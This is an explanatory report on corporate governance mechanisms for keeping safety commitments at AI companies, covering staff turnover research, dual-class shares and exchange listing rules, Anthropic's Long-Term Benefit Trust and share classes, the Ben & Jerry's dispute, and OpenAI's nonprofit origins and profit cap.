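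With annual turnover of 7%, about three-quarters of the original staff would remain after four years, compared with fewer than two-fifths at 21%. Long-serving employees seem to have been the most likely to leave, since companies that had changed their model employed fewer people with at least five years' service and more who had joined in the previous six months. Among the 54 companies with enough financial data, higher turnover was also associated with slower revenue growth.

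An AI company that recruits people by promising to put safety first could expect similar losses if it later dropped the promise, which gives its leaders a reason to keep it. If they drop it anyway, the people who care most about safety may leave, making the next change easier. The risk of losing staff could also discourage a company from becoming more cautious. If it has spent years hiring people who want to release models quickly, a strict new review process may drive some of them to a competitor.

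These results depend on founders accurately remembering their original ideas, often years later. The researchers also couldn't tell when the changes happened, so some companies may have changed their model because people were already leaving. Baron and his co-authors think this is unlikely, partly because some of the changes linked to the highest turnover would have been strange ways to keep staff. They still call their findings suggestive rather than definitive.

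Later work on the same group of companies looked at whether they survived. Hannan, Baron and colleagues argue in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (2006) that changing the founders' employment model does more damage than replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider. A summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) adds that a new chief executive did not, on average, significantly raise the risk of failure if the original model stayed in place. Hsu, Baron and colleagues report in *When (Organizational) Change Hurts* that companies that changed the model were three times as likely to fail. Struggling companies may be more willing to change their model, so the change may not have caused all those failures.

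The findings on formal procedures may be the most useful for safety, since testing rules and release reviews are formal procedures. Sixteen companies that began with the engineering model, or with no clear model, later became bureaucracies. They had significantly higher turnover than companies that started as bureaucracies, though only three companies in that comparison group remained bureaucracies throughout.

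Baron and his co-authors suspect that founders who began with formal procedures had planned for growth and hired people who could work that way. One such founder wrote an employee handbook as her first task as chief executive and introduced written performance reviews in the first year. She had also decided to hire a full-time personnel specialist when the company reached 50 employees. An AI company's founder could plan for a safety team or an outside review in the same way, and tell recruits about it before they joined.

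## Why must unequal voting shares be in place before a company lists?

Dual-class shares typically give the public one vote per share and founders ten, so founders can have enough votes to protect a safety clause even after selling most of the company. An American company can create these shares at any time before it lists, but stock exchange rules generally forbid creating them afterwards, even if the shareholders agree.

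### How ten votes per share add up

Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns ten of them, each with ten votes. The other 90 shares carry one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, with only 10% of the equity.

More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *e* of the company in shares with *k* votes each has *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*) of the votes. This is a majority when *e* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1), so a founder with ten-vote shares needs just over one-eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%. The founders in the earlier example owned 15% just before listing and could no longer win a shareholder vote alone. If their shares had carried ten votes each, they would have had 63.8% of the votes.

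Ten-vote shares usually turn into one-vote shares when their owner sells them on the market. A founder's share of the votes therefore falls quickly when the founder sells, but rises when other early shareholders sell. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) uses Google as an example. Its two founders had 26.3% of the equity and 55.6% of the votes in 2005. By early 2014 their equity had fallen to 13.9%, but they still had 55.7% of the votes, largely because other holders had converted and sold about 33 million ten-vote shares. If the founders had been the only ones to sell, their share of the votes would have dropped to 43.5%.

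### Where the exchange rule came from

*The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19C-4* (Bainbridge, 1991) traces the opposition of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) to unequal votes to a public outcry over the carmaker Dodge Brothers. In 1925 Dodge sold the public $130 million of bonds, preferred stock and non-voting common stock, while an investment bank controlled the company through voting shares that had cost it $2.25 million. The exchange became stricter the following year and banned non-voting common stock outright in 1940, although it made an exception for Ford in 1956.

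The ban came under pressure in the 1980s, when hostile takeovers multiplied and managers wanted a defence. A company would ask its shareholders to approve a second class of stock with ten votes a share, then distribute the new shares to everyone as a dividend, so everyone's share of the votes was unchanged at first. But investors had to convert the new shares into ordinary ones before selling them, which meant giving up the extra votes. As investors sold, the managers who kept their shares gained control without investing more money. Of 44 companies that adopted unequal votes between 1962 and 1984, 37 did so after January 1980. Another 34 followed between March 1986 and May 1987.

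In 1984, General Motors announced a second class of common stock with half a vote per share. The NYSE did not enforce its rule against unequal voting rights, and two years later it asked the SEC for permission to relax the rule. The SEC responded in July 1988 with Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges from listing any company that cut the voting rights of its existing common shareholders, even if those shareholders approved.

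The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down. *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1990) held that Congress had let the SEC regulate what companies tell shareholders before a vote and how they conduct the vote, but had left the number of votes per share to state law. The judges expressed no view on whether the rule was wise.

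The exchanges could still write such a rule for themselves, and the SEC encouraged them to. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval to Rule Changes* (1994) accepted a common policy for the NYSE, the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq. Under this policy, the voting rights of existing public shareholders "cannot be disparately reduced or restricted through any corporate action or issuance of stock". The policy gives four examples of what a listed company may not do:

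- make a share's votes depend on how long its owner has held it
- cap the number of votes that one holder can cast
- issue a new class of shares with extra votes
- offer to exchange existing shares for ones with fewer votes

An IPO is exempt because the company has no public shareholders yet. A company that goes public with both one-vote Class A shares and ten-vote Class B shares can issue more of either later, but a company that goes public with only Class A shares cannot add Class B afterwards.

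The SEC defended this distinction by arguing that people who buy low-vote shares know what they are getting. The same reasoning applies to investors who buy after a safety clause is in the charter.

A company can't avoid the rule by holding a shareholder vote. In 1998 a listed company with 20-vote and one-vote shares wanted to let holders convert their 20-vote shares into one-vote shares, and proposed that each class vote on the change separately. The NYSE refused because it feared that public investors would convert to get the more easily traded shares, leaving a large shareholder with a bigger proportion of the remaining votes. The SEC had argued in the 1980s that scattered shareholders could not organise against a bad proposal even when they had a vote. Bainbridge thinks the better objection is that the managers who propose these plans stand to gain from them.

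A company generally can't leave the exchange, issue the shares and then return either, because exchanges will usually refuse to relist it. The deadline is strict, but it can come quite late in a company's life. In Cremers and his co-authors' full sample, the median dual-class company listed 11 years after incorporation, which gave its founders that long to obtain their investors' consent.

### What a listed company can still do

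A listed company may issue a new class of shares with fewer votes than its existing shares, or none. This is very useful for founders who already have ten-vote shares. The table continues the example of the company with 100 shares.

| What happens | Founder's equity | Founder's votes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 52.6% |
| The company issues 25 one-vote shares | 8% | 46.5% |
| The company issues 25 non-voting shares instead | 8% | 52.6% |
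| The founder sells half the ten-vote shares | 5% | 34.5% |
| Every holder gets one non-voting share per share owned, and the founder sells all of those | 5% | 52.6% |

Google authorised non-voting Class C shares in 2012 and distributed them in April 2014, one for each share that investors already owned. The founders sold voting shares as well as non-voting ones. By 2018 their holdings of ten-vote shares and of non-voting shares had each fallen by about 7.5 million, which left them with 11.3% of the equity and 51.1% of the votes.

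Facebook, now called Meta, announced a similar plan in 2016, under which shareholders would receive two non-voting shares for each share they held. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, could then have sold two-thirds of his stake without losing any votes. In the announcement, Facebook stressed that unequal votes let a company concentrate on long-term investments. *Sticking around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) cites the announcement as a typical defence of unequal votes. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, shortly before the trial. The exchange rule did not prohibit the plan, but directors also owe duties to shareholders under Delaware law, and investors can sue over breaches of those duties.

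A company that listed with high-vote shares can also issue more of them to raise money or pay staff, but not just to keep someone in control. In 1999 the NYSE stopped a company from giving its controlling shareholder more 30-vote shares in exchange for one-vote shares. He had about 56% of the votes, and the company wanted to keep him above 50% while it paid for acquisitions with new stock.

The exchanges sometimes make exceptions for companies in trouble. In 1996 the NYSE considered the case of a company that urgently needed cash and had received only one proposal after approaching more than 95 possible buyers and investors. The investor offered $45 million for about 38% of the votes and the right to choose a majority of the directors for five years. The exchange allowed the deal, citing a strong business reason and no intention to disenfranchise anyone. A listed AI company could argue that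 safety is an equally good reason for a new voting arrangement, but it would find the danger harder to document than a shortage of cash.

Foreign companies have more freedom, because an American exchange will accept a change to their voting rights if their home country's law does not prohibit it.

### Do unequal votes become more costly with age?

Unequal voting shares have become common at technology companies. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. So did 41% of all companies that went public, compared with an average of about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

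Ritter also compared technology companies' shares with similar stocks in the three years after listing. Since 1980, companies with dual-class shares have done about 19 percentage points better than those stocks, and companies with a single class have done 2.4 points worse. The difference may arise because founders with the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on extra votes. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a company matures.

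Cremers and his co-authors studied a longer period, using data on 8,277 American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. They matched 563 of the dual-class companies to single-class companies that were in the same industry, had listed within two years of them and had similar assets. Where several companies qualified, they chose the one with the closest profitability. They then compared Tobin's q, the measure of market value relative to accounting value that Johnson and colleagues used for takeover defences.

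| Financial year-ends since listing | Average q, dual-class | Average q, single-class | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 3.20 | 2.81 | +0.39 |
| Third | 2.40 | 2.22 | +0.18 |
| Fifth | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.00 |
| Seventh | 1.76 | 2.06 | −0.30 |
| Ninth and later | 1.72 | 1.89 | −0.17 |

The dual-class companies started with a 14% advantage and had lost it by the fifth year. The gap in the last row could be due to chance. But after adjusting for size, profitability and other differences, Cremers and his co-authors found a discount of 0.23, which was probably not due to chance. In two of their three further checks, the discount appeared only from the ninth year.

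The result depends a good deal on the matching. In a simple comparison of all 8,277 companies, the dual-class ones had no advantage even at the start, partly because they tended to be larger, older and in different industries.

Two further results suggest why the advantage fades. It was concentrated in companies whose founders still held a top job and were under 50 at the IPO, which fits the idea that extra votes protect a founder with an unfinished plan. The gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity also widened, from 14.7 percentage points in the first year to 22.7 in the eighth. Insiders with many votes and little equity bear less of the loss from a bad decision. Companies where the gap had grown lost about 0.5 of q relative to single-class companies, while those where it had not grown lost under 0.2, which was statistically insignificant.

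Kim and Michaely studied 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015, counting a company as mature 12 years after its IPO. They compared these companies with single-class ones in the same industry and year, adjusting for size, debt, growth and similar features. Young dual-class companies had a q about 0.20 higher than their single-class counterparts. By maturity, their q had fallen by 0.216 more, roughly a tenth of the average q, which left the two groups about level. Both studies therefore find that the advantage disappears, but their results differ on whether a lasting discount follows.

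Kim and Michaely's other measures suggest that dual-class shares hurt mature companies. Profit margins and sales per employee declined more at dual-class companies than at single-class ones, and the number of patents they filed fell by 27% more. Kim and Michaely also examined 104 companies whose high-vote and low-vote shares both traded. The premium investors paid for the extra votes was 3.8 percentage points higher at mature companies, presumably because control was worth more to whoever had it.

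They also looked at how share prices moved when 88 single-class companies announced a switch to unequal votes, mostly in the mid-1980s. Shares in the young companies rose by about 3.5% relative to the market, while shares in the mature ones fell by about 1.2%. The exchange rule now prevents most such switches. If the estimates are right, the rule protects shareholders of mature companies but also blocks some changes that shareholders of young ones would have welcomed. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only 88 cases.

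Unequal votes may not have caused the decline. A company may get dual-class shares because investors are excited about it, and that excitement would have faded anyway. Kim and Michaely found a similar decline when they matched companies by their q at the IPO, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Should the extra votes expire?

A sunset is a clause that ends a special right after a set time or event. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed in 2017 that, a fixed number of years after the IPO, public shareholders should vote on whether to keep unequal voting rights. Cremers and his co-authors think their evidence supports such a vote if it comes no earlier than the seventh year.

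The case for a sunset rests on founders' reluctance to give up control voluntarily. Kim and Michaely found that mature companies' shares rose by 4.4% relative to the market when the companies announced that they would merge their share classes into one. At a company worth $1 billion, that is a gain of $44 million, but a founder with 10% of the equity would get only $4.4 million of it in exchange for losing control. Only 124 of the 695 dual-class companies in the larger sample that Cremers and his co-authors used had merged their classes within nine years.

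Many companies already have sunsets that rarely take effect. Of 373 dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015, Kim and Michaely found that 66.2% had at least one. Most of these clauses applied only if insiders transferred their high-vote shares or let their combined stake fall below a threshold, both of which insiders can avoid. Among 224 companies with such clauses, eight merged their share classes because of them. Only 6.4% of the 373 had a sunset based on time. Of the 17 whose date had passed, nine merged their share classes because of the clause, three merged them for other reasons, and five were acquired or left the exchange before the clause took effect.

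Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, among others, oppose sunsets based on age. One objection is that a date chosen at the IPO reflects the average company, and companies vary. Seven years may be too long for a founder who has run out of ideas and too short for one halfway through a difficult project. A founder who expects to lose control in year seven may also avoid investments that pay off in year ten, or sell the company in year six. Letting shareholders vote on an extension would reduce these problems, but as the vote approached, the founder would face the pressure to please shareholders that the extra votes were supposed to remove. Bebchuk and Kastiel have also suggested limiting the gap between votes and equity, which fits the finding that companies lost most value where the gap had widened.

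At an AI company, Tobin's q also can't distinguish a founder who wastes money from one who holds back a profitable model because it is dangerous. Ending unequal voting rights after seven years might remove a complacent founder, or it might remove the only person willing to delay a release when the company's models have become most powerful.

### What the extra votes do for safety

Unequal voting shares make later safety commitments easier to adopt. A founder with 52.6% of the votes can win the shareholder vote on the outside-testing clause without other shareholders' support, and can normally elect directors who will support the clause.

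The same founder can remove the clause just as easily, or never propose it. Zuckerberg has controlled most of Meta's votes since before it listed in 2012, through shares with ten votes each. He renamed the company in 2021 and spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality, and kept spending as the share price fell by almost two-thirds in 2022. A founder who can ignore investors to that extent could also hold back an AI model for years. In 2023, Meta instead began releasing its Llama models for others to download and modify. Supporters of open release say it lets more people find and fix flaws, while critics point out that users can strip out the safeguards and that the company can't recall the files. Meta's other shareholders did not have enough votes to require or prevent the releases.

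Sharing the votes among several people, as Anthropic's seven co-founders do with their Class F share, makes the outcome depend less on one person's judgement. Founders who want to bind themselves still need a separate restriction. If the charter requires an 80% vote to remove the testing clause, a founder with 52.6% of the votes needs another 27.4 percentage points, or about 58% of the votes held by others.

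## Can outsiders be given the power to choose directors after founding?

Founders who want a safety clause to last even if they stop supporting it have to give someone else power over the company. Anthropic did this two years after it started, by letting a trust elect some of its directors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call people given this kind of power mission guardians. Investors did not appoint them, but they can override investors for the sake of the company's mission.

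### How the trust got its seats

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. That status leaves the choice of directors to shareholders. In 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body of "five financially disinterested members". The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The trust holds a special share class, Class T, whose only real power is to elect and remove directors. At first the trust could elect only a minority of them, but its entitlement grew as the company passed certain dates and raised certain sums of money. This is a springing right, which founders write down early but which takes effect only when a later trigger is met. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis published in mid-2024, found that the trust would be able to elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and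 three from November 2024. The right to elect a majority therefore began more than three years after the company was founded.

The trust was slow to use its rights. It had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. By 2026 the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats. That October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written under a pseudonym, listed three sitting directors as the trust's choices: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. That the trust chose Liddell is an inference, since the announcement of his appointment did not mention the trust. The fourth seat had been empty since Kreps resigned in May.

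Narasimhan had joined only in April. If loops is right about Liddell, the trust's directors held a majority for a few weeks in the spring of 2026, about 17 months after the trust gained the right to one. After Kreps left, the board had three directors from the trust and three from shareholders. The charter let the chief executive break ties, so by leaving a seat empty, the trustees gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote.

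Even a full set of trust directors could not have approved some decisions on their own. Earlier versions of the charter referred to an unpublished list of decisions that needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred investors. Three directors out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%) would have fallen short of that threshold. Anthropic dropped this rule from its charter in September 2026, though loops thinks a separate contract with investors probably still gives their director some powers.

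### What each class of share controls

Anthropic rearranged its shares again for its stock market listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One vote per share on general matters, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
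| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

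The founders' 50.1% doesn't count when the trust elects its directors. If the board votes on whether to dismiss the chief executive, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three, and the founders have no shareholder vote on the question. The trustees can replace their directors, but they cannot order the company to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence depends on finding directors who will act.

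Changing the charter normally takes support from both the founders and the trust's directors. The founders could vote down the outside-testing clause from the earlier examples if the trust's four directors proposed it. If the founders wanted the clause, their three directors would need at least one of the trust's four to join them before shareholders could vote. Public investors could neither pass nor block it. A company in this position could adopt a commitment more easily than most companies can just before listing.

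The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes however little stock the founders own. They may have chosen this fixed percentage over the usual ten votes per share because they plan to give away most of their stock. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, and has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. At the IPO price the company had roughly 18 billion shares, so the seven founders together owned about 9%. Ignoring non-voting shares, ten votes per share would have given them just over half the votes at first, but only 16% after they gave away 80% of their stock.

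The founders must still agree on how to use the Class F votes. If a majority of them can't, those votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, so at least five have to leave first.

Anthropic has already set out in writing that its board will next split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The Class T share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

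### Who could switch the trust off?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has always had a supermajority override, which lets a large majority of shareholders change or end the arrangement. The trust's designers called it a "failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They explained that shareholders could use it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time because the need for commitment would grow as the technology became more powerful.

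Secondary accounts often give the threshold as 85% of the votes, a figure from an older charter that provided two ways to reach it.

| Period | Class-by-class route | Single-vote route |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of all votes |
| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock | 85% of all votes |

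Neither route was enough by itself. The charter also required approval from 75% of the board, or six of the seven directors, so any two of the trust's directors could have blocked the change. The trust, as the only holder of Class T, could also have blocked it in a separate class vote.

An override that works without the trustees' consent therefore cannot rely on an ordinary charter amendment. loops reached a similar conclusion about the September 2026 charter, which allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The 85% figure is a fair guide to how the company once thought about the threshold, but it may not be the rule today.

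Before the IPO, any group with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked an 85% vote. The founders held 9% of the company, which would have been enough only if nearly two-fifths of all shares carried no votes, but they might have had help. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. Employees might have sided with the founders too. Amazon and Google could have done little, because non-voting stock did not count. The founders were much stronger on the class-by-class route. Assuming they held equal stakes, any two of them had more than a quarter of the founders' stock and could refuse.

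Since the listing, an 85% vote of all shareholders has been impossible without the founders' 50.1%. If the founders supported a proposal, it would still need 34.9 of the 49.9 percentage points that Class A holders have, or about 70% of the Class A votes, so holders of slightly more than 30% of those votes could block it. If the founders could not agree among themselves, 85% of the Class A votes would have to be in favour.

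But the new structure may not use a vote of all shareholders. If founders and employees share power over the trust, as Mowshowitz thinks, that would explain why Anthropic created a class of employee shares that vote only on a few matters. Each group could then block the other. The designers had described the failsafe as protection for outside investors, but those investors would now have little say in it.

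### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Investors have reason to want some way of removing guardians, and the standard example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, who founded it in 1978, became known for their progressive politics. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board, on which most directors would be independent of Unilever and would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

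For about two decades, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Customers organised counterboycotts, an activist investor became involved, and the directors and Unilever went to court against each other. Several American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the group lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

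The directors also failed to stop sales in Israel, which they had argued were incompatible with the company's mission. In 2022, before the old licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. Three years later Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, so the directors could no longer cause trouble for Unilever.

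The guardians hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they intended, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble." Fried told Fortune that the arrangement was "ill-considered" because the directors could do as they liked and Unilever could not easily remove them.

The case is a useful warning, but the directors may not have caused the whole loss, since many things move the share price of a company as large as Unilever. The paper also discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes. The arrangement worked quietly for twenty years, which is longer than any AI company's structure has lasted.

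### Too little or too much

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to be timid and eventually give in to commercial pressure. A company can pay its managers more when profits rise, but nobody has a comparable way to pay a trustee for benefiting humanity. Meanwhile, founders, investors and employees with shares all press for growth, and the company needs to keep raising money.

Fried and Reiter accept that a lack of supervision can let guardians do nothing, but argue that it can also let a more determined guardian take a disastrous risk. They count only three companies whose guardians had a mission sharply opposed to investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors could not remove the guardians at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI, and both companies had a public crisis (at OpenAI, the brief dismissal of Sam Altman). Anthropic, where investors could override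 the guardians, had no such crisis.

Three companies are too few to show that the override made the difference. Anthropic is the youngest of them, and its trust had held the right to a board majority for only about 18 months when Fried and Reiter published. Ben & Jerry's would have looked like a success at that age and for many years afterwards.

Other companies with a mission and a controlling foundation don't settle the question either. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, but Fried and Reiter point out that these owners' goals largely match those of the other investors. The clothing company Patagonia has a mission that might conflict with profit, but no outside investors to object.

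An override makes guardians more acceptable to investors by making them weaker. Prospective shareholders know that a large enough majority could dismiss the trustees if they did something ruinous. Because the trustees know this too, Fried and Reiter expect Anthropic's guardians to avoid extreme steps, but concede that the same caution makes them more likely to do too little. Fried and Reiter also predict that few companies will deliberately install guardians whom investors can't remove.

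A guardian whom others can dismiss may still have considerable influence. Suppose the trust's directors delay a new model for some months, and the delay costs Anthropic 1% of its value, or $15 billion. To reverse it, the people who hold the override have to organise a vote, argue in public that the company should be less careful, and accept that some staff and customers may leave. If they expect this to cost 2% of the company's value, they will accept the delay. The directors can therefore impose any cost smaller than the cost of removing them, and a higher voting threshold raises that limit.

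Directors can also act before shareholders do. A board can postpone a release or replace an executive in a day, but scattered shareholders need weeks to hold a vote, and by then the directors may have persuaded people that their decision was right.

This protection is weakest where the public might need it most, because a model that is both very dangerous and very profitable could be worth 20% of the company, and then hardly any campaign would be too expensive. Much depends on who would have to run the campaign. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees now hold the override, Fried and Reiter's argument fits Anthropic less well than it did in May 2026, because outside investors can no longer rely on the override to protect their money. Employees may care more about the mission than a pension fund does. But many of them own shares, and Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 *Harvard Law Review*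 article arguing that staff with equity tend to put profit ahead of a company's social mission.

### Doubts about the trustees

Some critics think the trust has little power even before anyone uses the override. The main worry in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* is the unpublished trust agreement. The trust's designers had disclosed that the company, and groups of shareholders who have held large enough stakes for long enough, can "enforce" the agreement. That is unremarkable if it means they can sue trustees who break the trust's rules, but if it lets them tell the trustees how to use their powers, the trust is not independent. The analysis found no serious flaw in the charter itself and presented that as mildly good news.

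The charter does give the trust notice of some major transactions. The 2024 version required Anthropic to give the trust five days' notice before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the voting power. The September 2026 version also required notice before the company transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Five days is not long for part-time trustees to understand a complicated deal and instruct a board, but without notice they might learn of the deal only afterwards.

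Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that choosing five people as trustees was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped select the first trustees, and may have chosen people who share the mission or people who would not cause difficulties. Frazier also saw nothing in the prospectus that clearly required management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores them, but only if they learn that there was a decision to make.

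By October 2026 four of the five trustees were in place: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance, not safety. That may matter less because the trustees' job is to pick directors and judge their performance, and people who have run large institutions have practice at that. But a trustee who can't assess the evidence about a model will tend to rely on the company's account of it.

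The founders also keep a role in choosing directors. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

The trust therefore has real legal powers, but there is little public evidence of how it would use them against the founders. An outsider can't easily tell whether the trustees are weak or have just agreed with the founders so far.

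### Why it was not too late

Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's both changed their governance years after founding. Anthropic set up its trust two years after it was founded and issued the founders' share five years after. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was still asking shareholders to approve the founders' special class in September 2026. It issued the share in time for the IPO to close on 20 November. Ben & Jerry's got its guardians 22 years after it opened.

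The trust's design probably made it easier to get investors' consent in 2023. The Class T share took none of their profits. The trust could elect only a minority of directors at first and would not gain a majority for more than a year, so investors had time to see how the trustees behaved. If they behaved badly, investors could use the override. An investor who would have refused to give the trust an immediate, irremovable majority might well accept these terms.

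By 2026 the founders had a different advantage, because investors were eager to own Anthropic's stock and existing shareholders stood to gain from a listing that the founders would lead. Some of the largest backers held non-voting shares, so the founders had fewer people to persuade. A trust had also been able to choose much of the board for three years, so the founders' extra votes took less power from shareholders than they would have at an ordinary company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that without those votes, the founders' small stakes would have given them a limited say after the IPO.

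In each case, someone wanted a deal badly enough to accept the condition attached to it. Unilever wanted the ice cream brand, and Anthropic's investors wanted a stake in one of the most sought-after companies. Anthropic's leaders also wanted the trust, which mattered because the board had to propose the amendment.

Waiting may have made it necessary to offer investors an override, since founders who create a trust before they have investors don't need their consent. The advantage of acting early could be temporary, because the first large investor might demand an override before putting in any money. Fried and Reiter expect companies that install guardians from now on to include an override.

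Anthropic's public listing was a firmer deadline than its founding for giving outsiders the power to choose directors. The exchange rule that protects public shareholders' votes would apply to a new share that elects most of the board just as it would to one with 50.1% of the votes. If Anthropic had gone public without its Class T and Class F shares, it would have needed an exception from Nasdaq to create either of them later.

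## What did OpenAI's start as a nonprofit make possible later?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders and brought in investors later, whereas Anthropic raised money from investors before creating a trust to choose directors. When OpenAI planned in 2024 to end the nonprofit's control, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because the founders had set it up as a charity.

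Nobody owns a nonprofit corporation. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, which at OpenAI was to fund AI technology that would "benefit the public". According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. Delaware law does not let donors sue.

### How the profit cap worked

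In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to staff. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. When OpenAI announced the subsidiary, it said that only a minority of the directors could hold stakes in it, and that those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Investors also accepted a limit on their returns, with anything above it going to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

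| Total profits paid out | 1% of the total | Investor keeps | Nonprofit gets from this stake |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

Up to $100 billion, this investor has the same incentives as an ordinary shareholder. Beyond that, the investor gains nothing from more profit and so has no financial reason to support a dangerous release. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

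Later investors negotiated their own caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites a 2021 remark by Sam Altman that the cap was by then a single-digit multiple. Microsoft was not part of the round with the 100-times cap (Fortune, 2019), so the *Harvard Law Review* chapter probably overstates Microsoft's limit when it multiplies a $13 billion investment by 100 to get $1.3 trillion. OpenAI has not published the full terms.

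Investors gave up little in 2019 by accepting a cap of 100 times their investment, because a return that large was unlikely. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). If the cap had still applied, anyone who invested at a valuation below about $8.5 billion would have reached it, ignoring dilution from later share sales. So investors had much more to gain from removing the cap after OpenAI succeeded than when they agreed to it.

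### Why the board could not keep Altman out

The nonprofit's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and no shareholder could overrule it. But the board reinstated him within days because nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

OpenAI's staff stood to lose money from Altman's dismissal, according to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter. They had been expecting to sell some of their equity to outside investors, but after the dismissal investors began pulling out of such sales and considered valuing the equity at zero. Once Altman was back, the sale went ahead. It closed in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. At that price, a 0.01% stake was worth $8 million. Threatening to resign carried little risk, since Microsoft had promised everyone a job.

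Microsoft also supplied the computing power. Altman had said earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. The directors could have kept their seats, but they might have been left running a company with few researchers and no access to those servers.

In 2016, OpenAI's staff had no equity to lose, and no partner was ready to hire them all. The board had much the same legal powers in 2023, but by then it depended on employees who could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

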